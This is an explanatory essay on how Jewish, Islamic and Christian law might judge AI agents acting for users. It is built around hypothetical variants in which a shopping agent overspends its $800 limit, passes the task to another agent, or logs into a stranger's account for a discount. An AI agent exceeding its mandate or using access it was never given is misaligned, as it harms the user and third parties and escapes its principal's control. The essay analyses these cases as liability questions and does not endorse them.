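# Jewish, Christian and Islamic frameworks for judging AI agents and the authority delegated to them

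## AI agents, delegated authority and how three religious traditions reach moral judgements

Judaism, Christianity and Islam have long taught about people who act through others. Rabbis and Muslim jurists worked out when a messenger's purchase counts as the sender's own, who pays when something a person owns or sets in motion does damage, and which duties a person must perform himself. Christian writers have treated similar questions mostly in terms of conscience and responsibility. Religious authorities and scholars in all three traditions now apply this material to AI, including AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision.

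### What an AI agent is

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 systems by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, uses four traits together to identify agents: autonomy (working with minimal human oversight), goal complexity (planning and setting subgoals), environmental interaction (acting on the world through software tools) and generality (handling vague instructions and new tasks). A thermostat works unattended but would not qualify, because it makes no plans and has only one job.

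The clearest current examples come from shopping. In June 2026 the payments company Visa put its network inside ChatGPT, so that the system could choose a product and pay for it at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. Visa's Jack Forestell gave the example of a customer who wants wireless headphones for under $150, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with ChatGPT Wallet. Its personal agents take a purchase as far as the checkout, where the user approves it with a face scan or fingerprint, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. OpenAI plans to let users approve some purchases in advance by setting limits. Walmart's customers can already choose between approving every purchase and letting an agent spend up to a ceiling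 such as $50 or $200. Walmart compared this arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents so far.

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, *Project Deal* (2026), went further in removing human oversight. Agents running on its Claude models bought and sold used goods for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without human approval. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, and another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, wrote as if it had just moved into a new home. Most participants were happy with the results, but they were volunteers trading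 with colleagues in a market without swindlers. Anthropic does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

### A laptop for at most $800

A small purchase illustrates the questions that delegation raises. A user tells an agent to buy a used laptop for at most $800. In variant A, the agent spends $950. In variant B, it passes the job to a second agent. In variant C, it uses a stranger's account to get a discount.

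The user here is the principal, the person or body that gives an agent its authority and for whom it acts. The task and its limits (buy a used laptop for no more than $800) make up the mandate. Lawyers distinguish the authority that a principal states from the authority that circumstances imply. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of research on governing AI agents, sets out this distinction. The user presumably also allowed the agent to message sellers and book a delivery, though he mentioned neither. Variant A breaks a limit that he stated. Variant B depends on what he implied, since he neither allowed nor forbade a helper. Variant C has a further defect, because the user had no authority over the stranger's account and so could not have passed any on.

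The seller's position complicates Variant A, because the seller offered a laptop at $950 and an apparently authorised buyer accepted. Forestell told the Los Angeles Times that Visa will settle disputes by asking whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it properly. He conceded that the rules may have to change where both did their part and "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". The missing $150 is a problem of this kind, and somebody has to bear the loss.

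Variant B is a case of sub-delegation, in which an agent passes its task or authority to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility and making someone accountable for the outcome, as well as dividing up the work. The paper, by three Google DeepMind researchers, raises a concern about long chains. Present systems tend to comply with any request that does not violate a fixed safety rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can pass down the chain unquestioned. If the first agent asks the second for "a good used laptop" and leaves out the price limit, the second may spend $950 and still follow its instructions exactly. The chain can also end with a person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes online platforms that already let AI agents hire people for physical errands.

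The developer also shapes what the agent does. Krook calls the developer a third person in the room, who sets the agent's safeguards and writes standing instructions that apply to every request. A developer can, for instance, configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, in settings the user never sees. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of legal scholarship in The Regulatory Review, reports that Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them. If the $950 laptop came from a favoured shop, it is not obvious whether the agent was acting for the user or the developer.

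### Moral agents and the responsibility gap

In philosophy, "agent" can also mean a moral agent, a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A human estate agent is an agent in both senses. Software that negotiates the purchase of a laptop acts on someone's behalf, but it takes a separate argument to show that anyone could hold it responsible.

In current use, a "responsibility gap" is a harm for which no one seems fairly answerable, because the machine cannot bear blame and no human controlled or foresaw its act. Krook traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who pointed out in 2004 that manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but that a learning machine may act in ways its maker could neither foresee nor control. Society then has to ban the machine or put up with harms for which no one answers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people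 ordinarily hold the operator of a simpler machine responsible, but an autonomous system may have no operator.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) surveys literature that ties the responsibility gap to the refusal to count machines as moral agents. A gap also requires that no human can fairly be held to account, which is harder to establish than it sounds. In variant C, the user never asked for a break-in and the developer may have tried to train such conduct away, so neither foresaw that this agent would use this account. Both might still have known that an agent with web access and a price to beat could act improperly. Religious jurists were debating how much foresight responsibility requires, and whether a person can owe compensation without blame, long before there were computers.

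### What safety tests measure

Technical safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. An evaluator of the laptop agent might build a simulated shop and leave a stranger's password where the agent can find it. The evaluator would then record whether the agent can log in with the password, how often it does so when the discount requires it, and whether a payment cap stops a $950 charge. The results are frequencies under test conditions. A careful user would want them before handing over a credit card, but they do not determine who owes the seller or whether the user was wrong to delegate the purchase.

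By the end of 2025, developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 systems in the AI Agent Index. They had disclosed safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for four of the 13 systems with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index's compilers used only public documents, so some developers may have run tests that they did not publish.

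### The law that governance research leaves out

Scholars who ask who should answer for AI agents mostly begin from the common law of principal and agent, which judges developed in England, the United States and related systems. Raji and Bashir searched for work published between 2020 and 2025 on the governance of agentic AI, narrowed more than 3,000 results to 54 publications, and kept the 21 that had passed peer review. They found that these papers rely heavily on the common law when discussing whom an agent represents and who is accountable for it, and that civil, international, customary and religious law are missing.

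The finding needs some care because searches for phrases such as "agentic AI governance" would be unlikely to find a rabbi's writing about messengers. Raji and Bashir also excluded 552 papers on physical devices such as vehicles, drones and military equipment, and some religious writers on AI have discussed those devices. The Orthodox rabbi J. David Bleich, for example, published an article on autonomous cars in 2019. So a religious literature exists, but the review shows that it has not reached the people who write about governing agents.

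Their open problems would be familiar to a student of religious law. In one paper in the review, Noam Kolt finds it hard to set the limits of an AI agent's authority, and doubts that the rewards and penalties used to discipline human agents would work on software. Lior proposes identifying the principal by asking who was involved, who supervised and who could directly control the agent. Lawmakers are also addressing these issues. According to The Regulatory Review, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer agents to operate under documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope. Jewish law treats such matters under shlichut, its law of agency, and Islamic law under wakala, the contract by which one person acts for another.

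### How rabbis and Muslim jurists reach a ruling

A rabbi deciding a question of halakha, Jewish religious law, starts from the Talmud, the record of rabbinic debate whose Babylonian version took shape by about the sixth century. The Talmud often leaves a dispute open, so he turns to the codes that arrange the law by subject, above all Maimonides's *Mishneh Torah* of the twelfth century and Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch* of the sixteenth, and to earlier rabbis' answers to similar questions. His own written answer is called a responsum. With a new technology, most of the work is choosing the precedent. A rabbi could compare the agent in variant A to a messenger who overpaid, a faulty tool or an animal that got loose, and different rules would apply to each comparison.

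Judaism has no central authority to choose among the answers, as Tarantino observes in *Between Spirit and Silicon*, which compares Catholic, Jewish and Islamic responses to AI. By long custom, someone who puts a question to a rabbi is bound by the reply, while everyone else weighs the responsum by its author's standing and the strength of its reasoning. Orthodox and Conservative rabbis both regard halakha as binding, but they develop it differently. Orthodox authority tends to rest with individual decisors of great learning, who are reluctant to depart from the codes and settled precedent. Conservative rabbis allow more room for historical change, and their Committee on Jewish Law and Standards votes on responsa. Six votes are enough to approve one, so two contradictory responsa can both pass, and each congregation's rabbi chooses between them. Daniel Nevins's 2019 responsum on AI and autonomous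 machines is Conservative, so an Orthodox reader may find its arguments good without being bound by it.

Muslim jurists derive rulings from revelation through a human effort called fiqh. Their first sources are the Qur'an and the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Sunni jurists add the consensus of scholars and analogy from settled cases to new ones. Most belong to one of four schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which can disagree over the details of a contract. Jurists of the Twelver Shia, the largest Shia community, also draw on the teaching of the twelve Imams, whom they regard as Muhammad's rightful successors. They give reason a formal place but reject most of the analogies that Sunnis accept. Many modern jurists also consult the purposes of the law, which Tarantino lists as the protection of life, intellect, religion, lineage and property. Variant C would violate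 the protection of property regardless of what the user's contract with the developer allowed.

A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question. Sunnis generally treat it as a weighty opinion on which they may seek a second view from another scholar, whereas a judge's verdict binds the parties. A Twelver Shia without legal training is ordinarily expected to choose a living senior jurist, a marja', and follow his rulings. One marja's answer about AI agents would therefore bind only his own followers. Fiqh academies such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah bring jurists of several schools together to issue joint resolutions. These usually carry more weight than one scholar's fatwa, but courts enforce them only where a state has adopted them.

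### How churches teach

Christianity has much less law about everyday dealings. The Catholic Church has canon law, and Tarantino uses its rule on individual confession to argue that no one may automate the sacrament. But the canons offer little help with buying a laptop, and Catholics look to the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, whose statements carry different degrees of authority. Dogma calls for faith, while ordinary papal teaching, including most of what popes write in encyclicals, calls for a respectful submission of mind and will that falls short of faith. *Antiqua et nova*, the January 2025 note of two Vatican departments on artificial and human intelligence, was published with the pope's approval and shares in his teaching authority at a lower level. The Rome Call for AI Ethics of 2020, which IBM and Microsoft endorsed, is not binding, and Tarantino fears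 that it may remain mere exhortation.

Protestants have no common teaching office. They give final authority to the Bible, and the force of a church's statement on AI depends on that church's constitution. A resolution of the Southern Baptist Convention expresses the view of the delegates at one meeting and does not bind its congregations. The Eastern Orthodox churches accept the ancient ecumenical councils as binding, and a synod of bishops leads each self-governing church. Modern Orthodox statements on social and technical questions mostly offer pastoral guidance.

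### Rulings, teachings and proposals

These differences matter when someone reports what a religion holds about AI. A mufti who tells the user in variant A that he need not accept the $950 laptop has given a legal ruling, which decides the case for people who recognise his authority. A Vatican text that holds human beings responsible for the machines they use is a doctrinal teaching, which addresses the whole Church but leaves open who pays the extra $150. A professor who argues that Jewish law could treat software as a messenger has made a proposal, which other scholars can reject without breaking Jewish law. *Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, is also a proposal. It suggests that approaching the subject through moral agency and Jewish law "may not be particularly fruitful", and that Jewish sources leave considerable room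 to regard an AI as a person without lowering the value of human beings.

Summaries easily blur the distinction. Tarantino writes that fatwas on AI stress intention, but she cites no fatwa to support this. Without the name of the mufti and his school, a Muslim reader cannot tell whether the statement binds him.

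## Can a machine be an agent in Jewish law?

A rabbi classifying an AI shopping agent would probably start with shlichut, the Jewish law of agency, under which the act of an agent (a shaliach, or messenger) counts as the act of the principal. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a responsum that the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none, Nevins (2019) applied this law to machines. He concluded that a machine cannot be an agent in the full sense and that liability stays with a human being. Grossman (2024) surveyed the subject from an Orthodox standpoint in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*. He knew of little other rabbinic writing on it and called Nevins's article thoughtful and comprehensive.

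### Who can act for whom

The Mishnah, the law collection of about 200 CE on which the Talmud comments, introduces agency through marriage. A man may betroth a woman in person or through an agent, and she may accept in either way. The Talmud also allows agents for divorce, tithing and purchases, such as buying a Passover lamb for a group. It derives the general rule from Exodus 12:6, where the whole community of Israel slaughters the lamb. Only one person does the slaughtering, so Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korcha concludes that a person's agent is legally like the person himself. The principal is betrothed as soon as his agent correctly carries out the betrothal, even if the agent is in another city.

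In Jewish law, an agent must have understanding and share the principal's obligations. The *Tur*, a fourteenth-century code that Nevins cites, excludes minors and people whom ancient law classed as lacking understanding. That class included deaf-mutes, whose status modern rabbis have since reconsidered. Rabbi Yannai inferred from a verse about tithes that agents must belong to the covenant, as their principals do. Later authorities generalised this into a rule that a Jew cannot appoint a non-Jew as an agent, because non-Jews are not subject to the commandments that bind Jews. The *Tur* accepts women and slaves as agents because they have understanding and are subject to some of the commandments.

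Rabbis have applied the requirement of shared obligation less strictly in business. Moses Sofer (1762–1839) accepted the purchase of an animal through a non-Jewish agent because local law had a similar rule of agency. Shneur Zalman Fradkin of Lublin held that non-Jews may conduct business for Jews but may not complete commandments for them. So buying a laptop is an easier case than delivering a bill of divorce, although the agents in these rulings were people who understood the job.

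One person's act can also benefit another without ordinary agency. In the Talmudic page translated in Hadran's *Bava Metzia 10*, Rav Nachman says that whatever a labourer finds while hired for general work belongs to his employer, because the labourer's hand is like the employer's hand. Rava objects that a labourer may quit at midday, and Rav Nachman replies that his hand is still the employer's until he quits. If an AI agent were its user's hand in this sense, the user could buy things through it without anyone proving that software has obligations, but would have no separate agent to blame when it bought the wrong thing.

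### The elephant and the monkey

The Talmud's closest case to a non-human messenger concerns Sabbath boundaries. Jews may walk only a limited distance outside their town on the Sabbath, but they can extend it in one direction by placing food at a chosen spot beforehand. According to tractate Eruvin 31b, sending the food with an elephant or a monkey does not extend the limit unless the sender has told another person to receive the food from the animal and set it down.

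The rabbis then ask what happens if the animal never arrives, and Rav Hisda answers that the sender must stand and watch it. They also ask what happens if the person at the other end refuses to take the food. Rav Yehiel replies that an agent is presumed to carry out his task, a presumption that covers the human recipient but not the animal.

Later authorities called this kind of step "the act of a monkey" and applied the idea to divorce. A husband could send a bill of divorce through a non-Jewish courier because he appointed a Jew at the destination, in his letter, as the agent who would deliver it. The courier only moved the document. Nevins infers from these cases that if a person with the relevant obligation both starts and completes an act, someone or something without that obligation may perform the middle of it.

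Some current products fit the pattern fairly well. A user who sends ChatGPT Wallet to find headphones and then approves the purchase with a fingerprint has started and finished the transaction himself. But an agent with a standing budget of $200 completes the purchase with nobody watching. A rabbi might accept a receipt sent promptly in place of the watching Rav Hisda required, since the worry was that the food would not arrive, but that would be a new ruling.

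A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the act of a monkey involves no discretion, while much of a shopping agent's usefulness comes from it. The sender decides in advance what the elephant or courier will carry and who will receive it, whereas a shopping agent selects the laptop, the seller and sometimes the price.

### No agency for transgression

The rabbis limit agency with the rule that "there is no agency for transgression", which matters a great deal for AI agents. If A tells B to fetch an ox from C's barn and B steals it, B is liable and cannot plead that he was following orders. The Talmud's reason, as translated in Sefaria's *The Algorithm Ate My Homework*, is that when the words of the Master (God) conflict with those of the student (a human being), one listens to the Master, so B should have refused.

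A person who sends someone else to do wrong still bears some of the guilt. Maimonides discusses a man who asks another to smash a third person's dishes and promises him that he will not have to pay. The man who smashes the dishes must pay for them, but Maimonides calls the man who asked him a partner in the sin. Shammai the Elder, a teacher of the first century BCE, went further. In the Talmudic text on Sefaria, he holds the sender liable for a killing, because the Bible blames King David for the death of Uriah, which David had arranged through his general Joab. The Talmud allows that Shammai may have meant liability before Heaven, which no human court enforces.

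The rule has exceptions. Someone who uses an agent to misuse Temple property is liable himself, provided the agent does what he was told. A thief is also liable when another person slaughters or sells the stolen animal for him. Hadran's *Kiddushin 43* explains that these cases do not overturn the rule because the rabbis do not generalise from an exception that the Torah states twice.

### The courtyard that steals

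All this assumes that the agent could have been held responsible for the wrong. The Talmud tests this assumption with the case of a courtyard. A courtyard can acquire ownerless objects for its owner without his touching them, and some rabbis explained this by treating it as his agent. But Exodus 22:3 makes a thief pay double when the stolen animal is found "in his hand", and the rabbis extended the verse to his roof, courtyard and enclosure. If the courtyard is an agent, then it can be an agent for theft, which should be impossible.

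In Bava Metzia 10b, two rabbis limit the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing. Ravina applies it only when the agent is himself subject to the obligation. A courtyard has no duty to refrain from stealing, so its owner is liable. Rav Sama applies the rule only when the agent can choose whether to act. A courtyard has no choice about what people put in it, so again the owner is liable.

Ravina's answer faces an objection. A married woman or a slave in Talmudic times typically had no property from which to pay a fine. If someone told one of them to steal, would that person be liable because the thief was not? The reply is that the woman and the slave are liable but lack the means to pay, and they must pay for the damage once the woman is divorced or the slave is freed. Ravina's test is therefore whether a duty applies to the agent, even if the agent cannot pay. Presumably, having money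 does not create such a duty. Giving an AI agent its own bank account or an insurance policy would help the people it harms, but it would not make the agent subject to a commandment.

Ravina and Rav Sama disagree in two further cases. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but an ordinary Israelite may. If a priest sends an Israelite to betroth a divorcée for him, the Israelite can decline, but the prohibition does not apply to him. The priest is therefore liable according to Ravina and exempt according to Rav Sama. They disagree in the same way when a man asks a woman to cut a boy's hair in a way that the Torah forbids only to men. Nevins reads the discussion as ultimately finding the two positions compatible, and he combines them so that the rule applies only when an agent can both resist the order and suffer the consequences of obeying it. In the case of the priest and the Israelite,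 however, a judge would have to choose between the two positions.

A person who sends a competent friend to steal a goat is exempt from the thief's penalty, because the friend should have refused, but a person who uses his courtyard to steal the goat must pay double himself. If machines are like courtyards, a principal can be more liable for a wrong he commits through a machine than for the same wrong done through another person.

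Another Talmudic case makes this less certain. Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5* discusses someone who sends a fire with a minor or a person without understanding, and the fire does damage. Human courts exempt the sender, though he is liable before Heaven. The *Mekhilta*, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, reaches the opposite result for a man who hands his sheep to such a person and lets them graze in someone else's field: the owner pays. A later commentator, in the *Torah Temimah*, explains that the owner has in effect left his animals unguarded. His liability comes from the duty to guard property under Jewish damages law, not from agency. The courtyard and fire cases therefore support different conclusions, and a rabbi who wants to hold a machine's user liable through agency has to explain why the machine resembles the courtyard.

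### Nevins's argument

Nevins's argument runs as follows:

1. Liability for a wrong passes from the principal to the agent only if the agent is subject to the obligation and free to refuse.
2. Machines carry out tasks within parameters that people give them. They cannot set goals of their own or refuse orders that fall within those parameters.
3. Machines have no legal standing, and it would be as absurd to whip a self-driving car for murder as to punish a courtyard for stealing a goat.
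4. A machine therefore fails both Ravina's test and Rav Sama's.
5. Liability stays with the person who appointed it.

On Nevins's account, machines in 2019 failed both rabbis' tests, so the principal was liable whichever test a judge used. Nevins therefore did not need to decide between the two rabbis.

Nevins recognises that the last step leaves open whether the principal is the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor or the user. He answers that liability should rest with the person most responsible for the specific action, which gives a court a criterion but does not settle who meets it. He also doubts whether it is fair to hold users liable for conduct they neither understood nor closely controlled, and he turns to the law of damages to address this.

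Nevins (2025) returns to the subject in *Chukat 5785*, a commentary on the weekly Torah reading, this time discussing agentic AI that books appointments and buys plane tickets, and its use in health care, policing and warfare. He writes that an agent must remain responsible for its actions, and asks whether a machine could suffer shame, fines, corporal punishment or execution. He concludes that it is best not to give machines autonomous power to act in the world if they act without effective oversight and cannot be held responsible.

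This conclusion is stronger than the one Nevins reached in 2019. The responsum placed liability on a person because the machine could not bear responsibility, so that somebody would always answer for the harm. In 2025 he treats the same inability as a reason not to delegate. The law of agency supports only part of this. An elephant cannot bear responsibility either, yet the rabbis allowed one to carry the food while its owner watched. Nevins's phrase "without effective oversight" keeps him within that precedent. The sources support a limit on unsupervised delegation, but an argument against delegating to machines at all would need another basis.

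### When a model refuses an order

The second premise has aged worst. Scribe Quarterly (2025) reprinted the passage in its winter issue with a warning that a six-year-old text was several lifetimes old for AI. Commercial models now refuse some requests they could carry out, such as requests for malicious code, even when the user insists. They therefore have some ability to refuse, though a narrow one, as the Google DeepMind paper on delegation pointed out.

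Nevins could reply that he was speaking only of orders within a machine's operational parameters, and that developers set those parameters when they train a model to decline certain requests. But any order a machine refuses would then fall outside its parameters by definition, so no behaviour could count against his premise. Nevins did not rely on this defence when discussing future systems. He imagined an AI assistant that recognises its user as an alcoholic and declines to drive him to a liquor store without first consulting a relative or a doctor. He thought that such systems might eventually qualify as full moral agents.

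Rav Sama's wording gives some support to counting a machine that can refuse as an agent. He contrasts an agent who can decline with a yard in which people place things regardless, and a model that will not log in with a stranger's password is plainly not a yard. But his test also uses the word "wants", which assumes an agent who wishes or does not wish to do a thing, and it is unclear whether software wishes anything.

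Universitas Scholarium's *The Long Hand* proposes a stricter requirement. A true agent must be capable of "legible refusal", meaning that others can recognise when he refuses because he places a higher norm above his master's word. Current models fail this test, according to the essay, so an AI agent is its owner's long hand. The proposal has no rabbinic authority, and the "scholars" whose debate it reports appear to be AI characters. It also demands more than Rav Sama, who did not require an agent to give reasons. Its practical suggestion is easier to accept: a system should log each refusal with the norm behind it and make anyone who overrides the refusal explicitly acknowledge doing so, so that a judge can see who made the decision.

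How often an agent refuses may matter too. Torat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* describes a ruling by Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish authority whose glosses on the *Shulchan Aruch* Ashkenazi Jews generally follow. Isserles cites an earlier view that agency for transgression is valid when the agent is a known violator of Jewish law. A sender can ordinarily expect his agent to obey God and refuse, but someone who hires a habitual thief cannot. By analogy, a user who picks a model because its safeguards have been removed could not avoid responsibility on the grounds that it could in theory have refused. The Shakh, a seventeenth-century commentator, disagrees with Isserles. He bases the rule against agency for transgression on biblical verses rather than on what the sender expects, so the agent's record makes no difference.

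Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a model's refusals do satisfy Rav Sama. The results would then look like this when the user orders something forbidden:

| Intermediary | Ravina's test | Rav Sama's test |
|---|---|---|
| A courtyard used for theft | Owner liable | Owner liable |
| An Israelite sent by a priest to betroth a divorcée | Priest liable | Priest exempt |
| An AI agent that cannot refuse | User liable | User liable |
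| An AI agent that can refuse but complies | User liable | User exempt |

The bottom right-hand cell is a responsibility gap. The user is not liable because the machine could have declined, and nobody can collect from the machine. The Talmud's own case has the same structure, since the Israelite is not subject to the prohibition that the priest wanted him to breach. This is rare among people, because most of them are subject to most of the same prohibitions. With AI agents it would be normal, and better safety training would make it more common.

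### Which test the codes follow

Isserles settles the matter in Ravina's favour. In his gloss on 182:1 of *Hoshen Mishpat*, the civil law part of the *Shulchan Aruch*, he writes that the rule against agency for transgression applies only when the agent is subject to the obligation. If the agent is not subject to it, the agency is valid even for a transgression, and the principal is liable. Under this ruling, a machine's capacity to refuse does not affect the principal's liability. Nevins's conclusion therefore holds even though his second premise fails, because the part of his argument that rests on Ravina is enough to support it.

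Rabbis have disagreed about the status of an artificial man made by mystical means, which bears on whether a machine could ever meet Ravina's test. Grossman reports that Tzadok of Lublin thought the commandments would not apply to such a being, while Gershon Leiner of Radzyn thought a fully sentient one would count as human in every respect. Neither view supports the idea that present software has religious duties.

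Applying Isserles to machines remains a problem because he is writing about an agent, and the *Tur* says that someone without understanding cannot be one. The Israelite in the priest's case fits Isserles's words exactly, since he has understanding but is not subject to the prohibition. A machine arguably neither has understanding nor is subject to the prohibition, like the child who carries the fire, whose sender the courts exempt. Yet Ravina makes the owner of a courtyard pay, although a courtyard has no understanding either.

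One way to reconcile the cases is to look at how far the intermediary departs from what its sender arranged. A courtyard adds nothing to its owner's plan, while a child with a fire may do something nobody planned. An AI agent that carries out a plain order to steal would resemble the courtyard, and one that steals without being told to would resemble the child. No code of Jewish law states this distinction for machines, but it fits the precedents better than a single answer for every AI agent.

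The disagreement reflects an older question about how an agent's liability affects the principal's. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham contrasts two medieval views in his lectures. Rashi treats liability as passing between principal and agent, so that one is liable only if the other is not. Isaiah di Trani, in the Tosafot Rid, holds that the agent is always liable and asks whether the principal is liable as well. Rashi's view makes it easy to hold a machine's user liable, because the machine cannot be. Di Trani's view requires a separate reason for doing so.

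### Exceeding instructions and passing them on

Most complaints about a shopping agent will concern ordinary mistakes, and Jewish law protects principals generously against these. An agent has authority only to do what his principal asked. Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 6* includes an early example about the misuse of Temple property. The owner is liable if the agent follows his instructions, but the agent alone is liable if he departs from them.

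Commercial law has a similar principle, which lets a principal tell his agent, "I sent you to improve, not to harm." A buyer who pays less than one-sixth above the proper price ordinarily has no remedy. Under Tractate Kiddushin 42b, however, if the buyer acted through an agent, even a small error in price allows the principal to cancel the sale. Maimonides codifies this rule in the *Mishneh Torah*, along with the rule that an agent who departs from his instructions has achieved nothing.

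Maimonides adds a qualification to protect the other party. The sale is void and the goods go back only if the agent disclosed that he was buying for someone else. Otherwise the sale stands, and the agent and his principal must settle the matter between themselves. Maimonides also distinguishes between exceeding a mandate and replacing it. An agent told to sell a field of one measure who sells two has validly sold one, because he carried out his instructions and then added to them. But an agent told to sell two measures who sells only one has sold nothing, because he did something different from what the owner asked.

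An agent may appoint another agent, within limits. The Talmud derives this rule from the biblical law of divorce. A messenger who falls ill while carrying a bill of divorce may pass it to someone else. If the husband also asked him to collect an object from the wife, he cannot send a substitute because, according to the Mishnah, the husband might not want his property in another person's hands. The Talmud also teaches that mere words cannot be handed on to an agent. People whom a husband tells to write a bill of divorce must therefore write it themselves, since they have received only an instruction. These rules come from divorce law, which is stricter than the law of sale, so a rabbi applying them to a machine would be arguing by analogy.

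### The laptop again

In variant A, the agent pays $950 against a limit of $800. If the agent were a human shaliach who said he was buying for someone else, the user could cancel the purchase. If he had not said so, the seller would keep the $950 and the user would have a claim against the agent for exceeding his mandate. Software cannot take the undisclosed shaliach's place, because it can neither become the buyer if the user drops out nor compensate the user afterwards. A shop that wants certainty should therefore find out whether it is dealing with an AI agent and check the agent's limit before accepting the money.

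Treating the agent as the user's hand makes his position worse. Suppose the laptop is worth $900, so the overcharge is only $50. A principal could cancel if his human agent made this mistake, but not if he made it himself, and someone who buys with his own long hand has in effect made it himself. The user could argue that he never agreed to any price above $800. But he told only his software about the limit, so the seller could answer with another Talmudic principle, that unspoken intentions have no legal force. A ruling that AI agents are mere tools therefore makes users most answerable for their machines and also takes away the protection that agency law would give them. Neither Nevins nor *The Long Hand* discusses this disadvantage.

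Variant B depends on what the first agent passes to the second. If it passes on only the request for a laptop, the rule about mere words counts against the delegation. If it also passes on the user's card details, the husband's objection applies, because the user may not want his property in a stranger's hands. In either case, software cannot appoint an agent if it cannot be one itself. But it may be able to carry a message, like the courier who carried the bill of divorce. If the first agent proposes a particular person to inspect and collect the laptop, and the user approves him, the user has appointed a human agent and the software has only carried the message. If the software hires somebody without telling the user, nobody with the capacity to appoint an agent has done so.

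Liability in Variant C depends on who thought of using the stranger's account. If the user told a human friend to log in with it, the friend would bear the legal liability and the user would share the guilt. If he gave the same order to an AI agent, he would be liable under Ravina's test, as Isserles codifies it, even though the system sometimes refuses such orders.

In the original example, though, the user asked only for a laptop, and the agent found the account on its own. Ravina's rule covers a principal who sends someone to commit a wrong, which this user did not do. The nearest precedent in the law of agency is the case of a person who sends fire with a child. The sender is exempt in court but answers to Heaven. To make the user compensate the stranger, a rabbi would have to show that the user failed to guard something dangerous that belonged to him, as the owner of the sheep did.

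## Can a machine be an agent in Islamic law?

Muslim jurists treat agency as a contract called wakala, in which a principal (muwakkil) authorizes an agent (wakil) to act for him. In commercial matters they ask whether the agent has the mental capacity to act, whereas the rabbis asked whether he shared the principal's religious obligations. Most Muslim writers on AI conclude that software lacks this capacity, but they disagree about what that means for the buying and selling people already do through software.

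### How wakala works

Jurists compiled the Ottoman Empire's civil code between 1869 and 1876, mainly from Hanafi law. According to an English translation, *Ottoman Majalla* (2012), a wakala begins with an offer and an acceptance. Someone who says nothing but starts the job has accepted. Someone who refuses and later does the job anyway has no authority. *Islamic Laws*, a manual of rulings by the Twelver Shia marja' Ali al-Sistani, likewise requires no set form of words, so handing a person goods to sell is enough if he takes them. But it requires both people to be sane and to intend to make the agreement. An AI agent that starts shopping when its user types a request behaves like someone who accepts by conduct, but it would meet Sistani's requirement of intent only if software can intend something.

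The principal may give general authority or limit it by a condition, a date or a price, such as telling his agent to sell a watch for no less than 1,000 piastres. He must also describe the job well enough for the agent to do it. "Buy a horse" is sufficient, but "buy cloth" is not unless he adds the kind or the price or leaves the choice to the agent. A request for a pearl must include a price. The principal need not specify quality, but the purchase has to suit his circumstances. If an agent buys an Arab horse at 20,000 piastres for a man who hires out horses, the agent has bought it for himself. A request for a used laptop at no more than $800 would be clear enough, but "buy me something for the kitchen" would probably fail.

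If an agent buys in his own name, the goods belong to the principal, but the agent must pay the seller, from his own money if necessary, and then recover the price from the principal. If he buys in the principal's name, the seller deals directly with the principal, and the agent's position is close to that of a messenger, who only carries words and goods. In the code's example, a man tells a horse dealer that someone else wants a horse, then brings back the dealer's price and the horse, which the buyer accepts. ChatGPT Wallet does much the same when it waits for the user to approve a purchase. A jurist could accept software in this role fairly easily, because a messenger makes no decisions.

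An agent holds his principal's property as a trustee. If the property is lost or destroyed without his fault or negligence, the principal bears the loss. An agent sent to buy goods may not sell his own goods to the principal. That rule is relevant to developers who steer shopping agents towards retailers that share revenue with them, but a jurist would have to extend the rule to cover this, because taking a commission is not quite the same as selling one's own goods.

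A wakala ends when the agent finishes the job, when either party dies or loses his sanity, or when one of them withdraws, unless withdrawing would affect a third party's rights. A dismissal takes effect only when the agent learns of it, and whatever he does before then is valid. By analogy, a user who cancels an order would still be bound by it if his AI agent paid before receiving the cancellation. An AI agent with a standing budget would lose its authority when the user died, although it might well go on spending.

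### Capacity, debts and religious duty

Jurists call legal capacity ahliyya and divide it into two parts. The capacity to hold rights and duties (ahliyyat al-wujub) comes with being human. *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System* (Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati, 2026) explains that a foetus can inherit but cannot owe anything, while a child, once born, can do both, with a guardian paying on the child's behalf. The capacity to act (ahliyyat al-ada') depends on reason ('aql). An infant has none of it, a child who has reached discernment (tamyiz) has some, and a sane adult has it in full.

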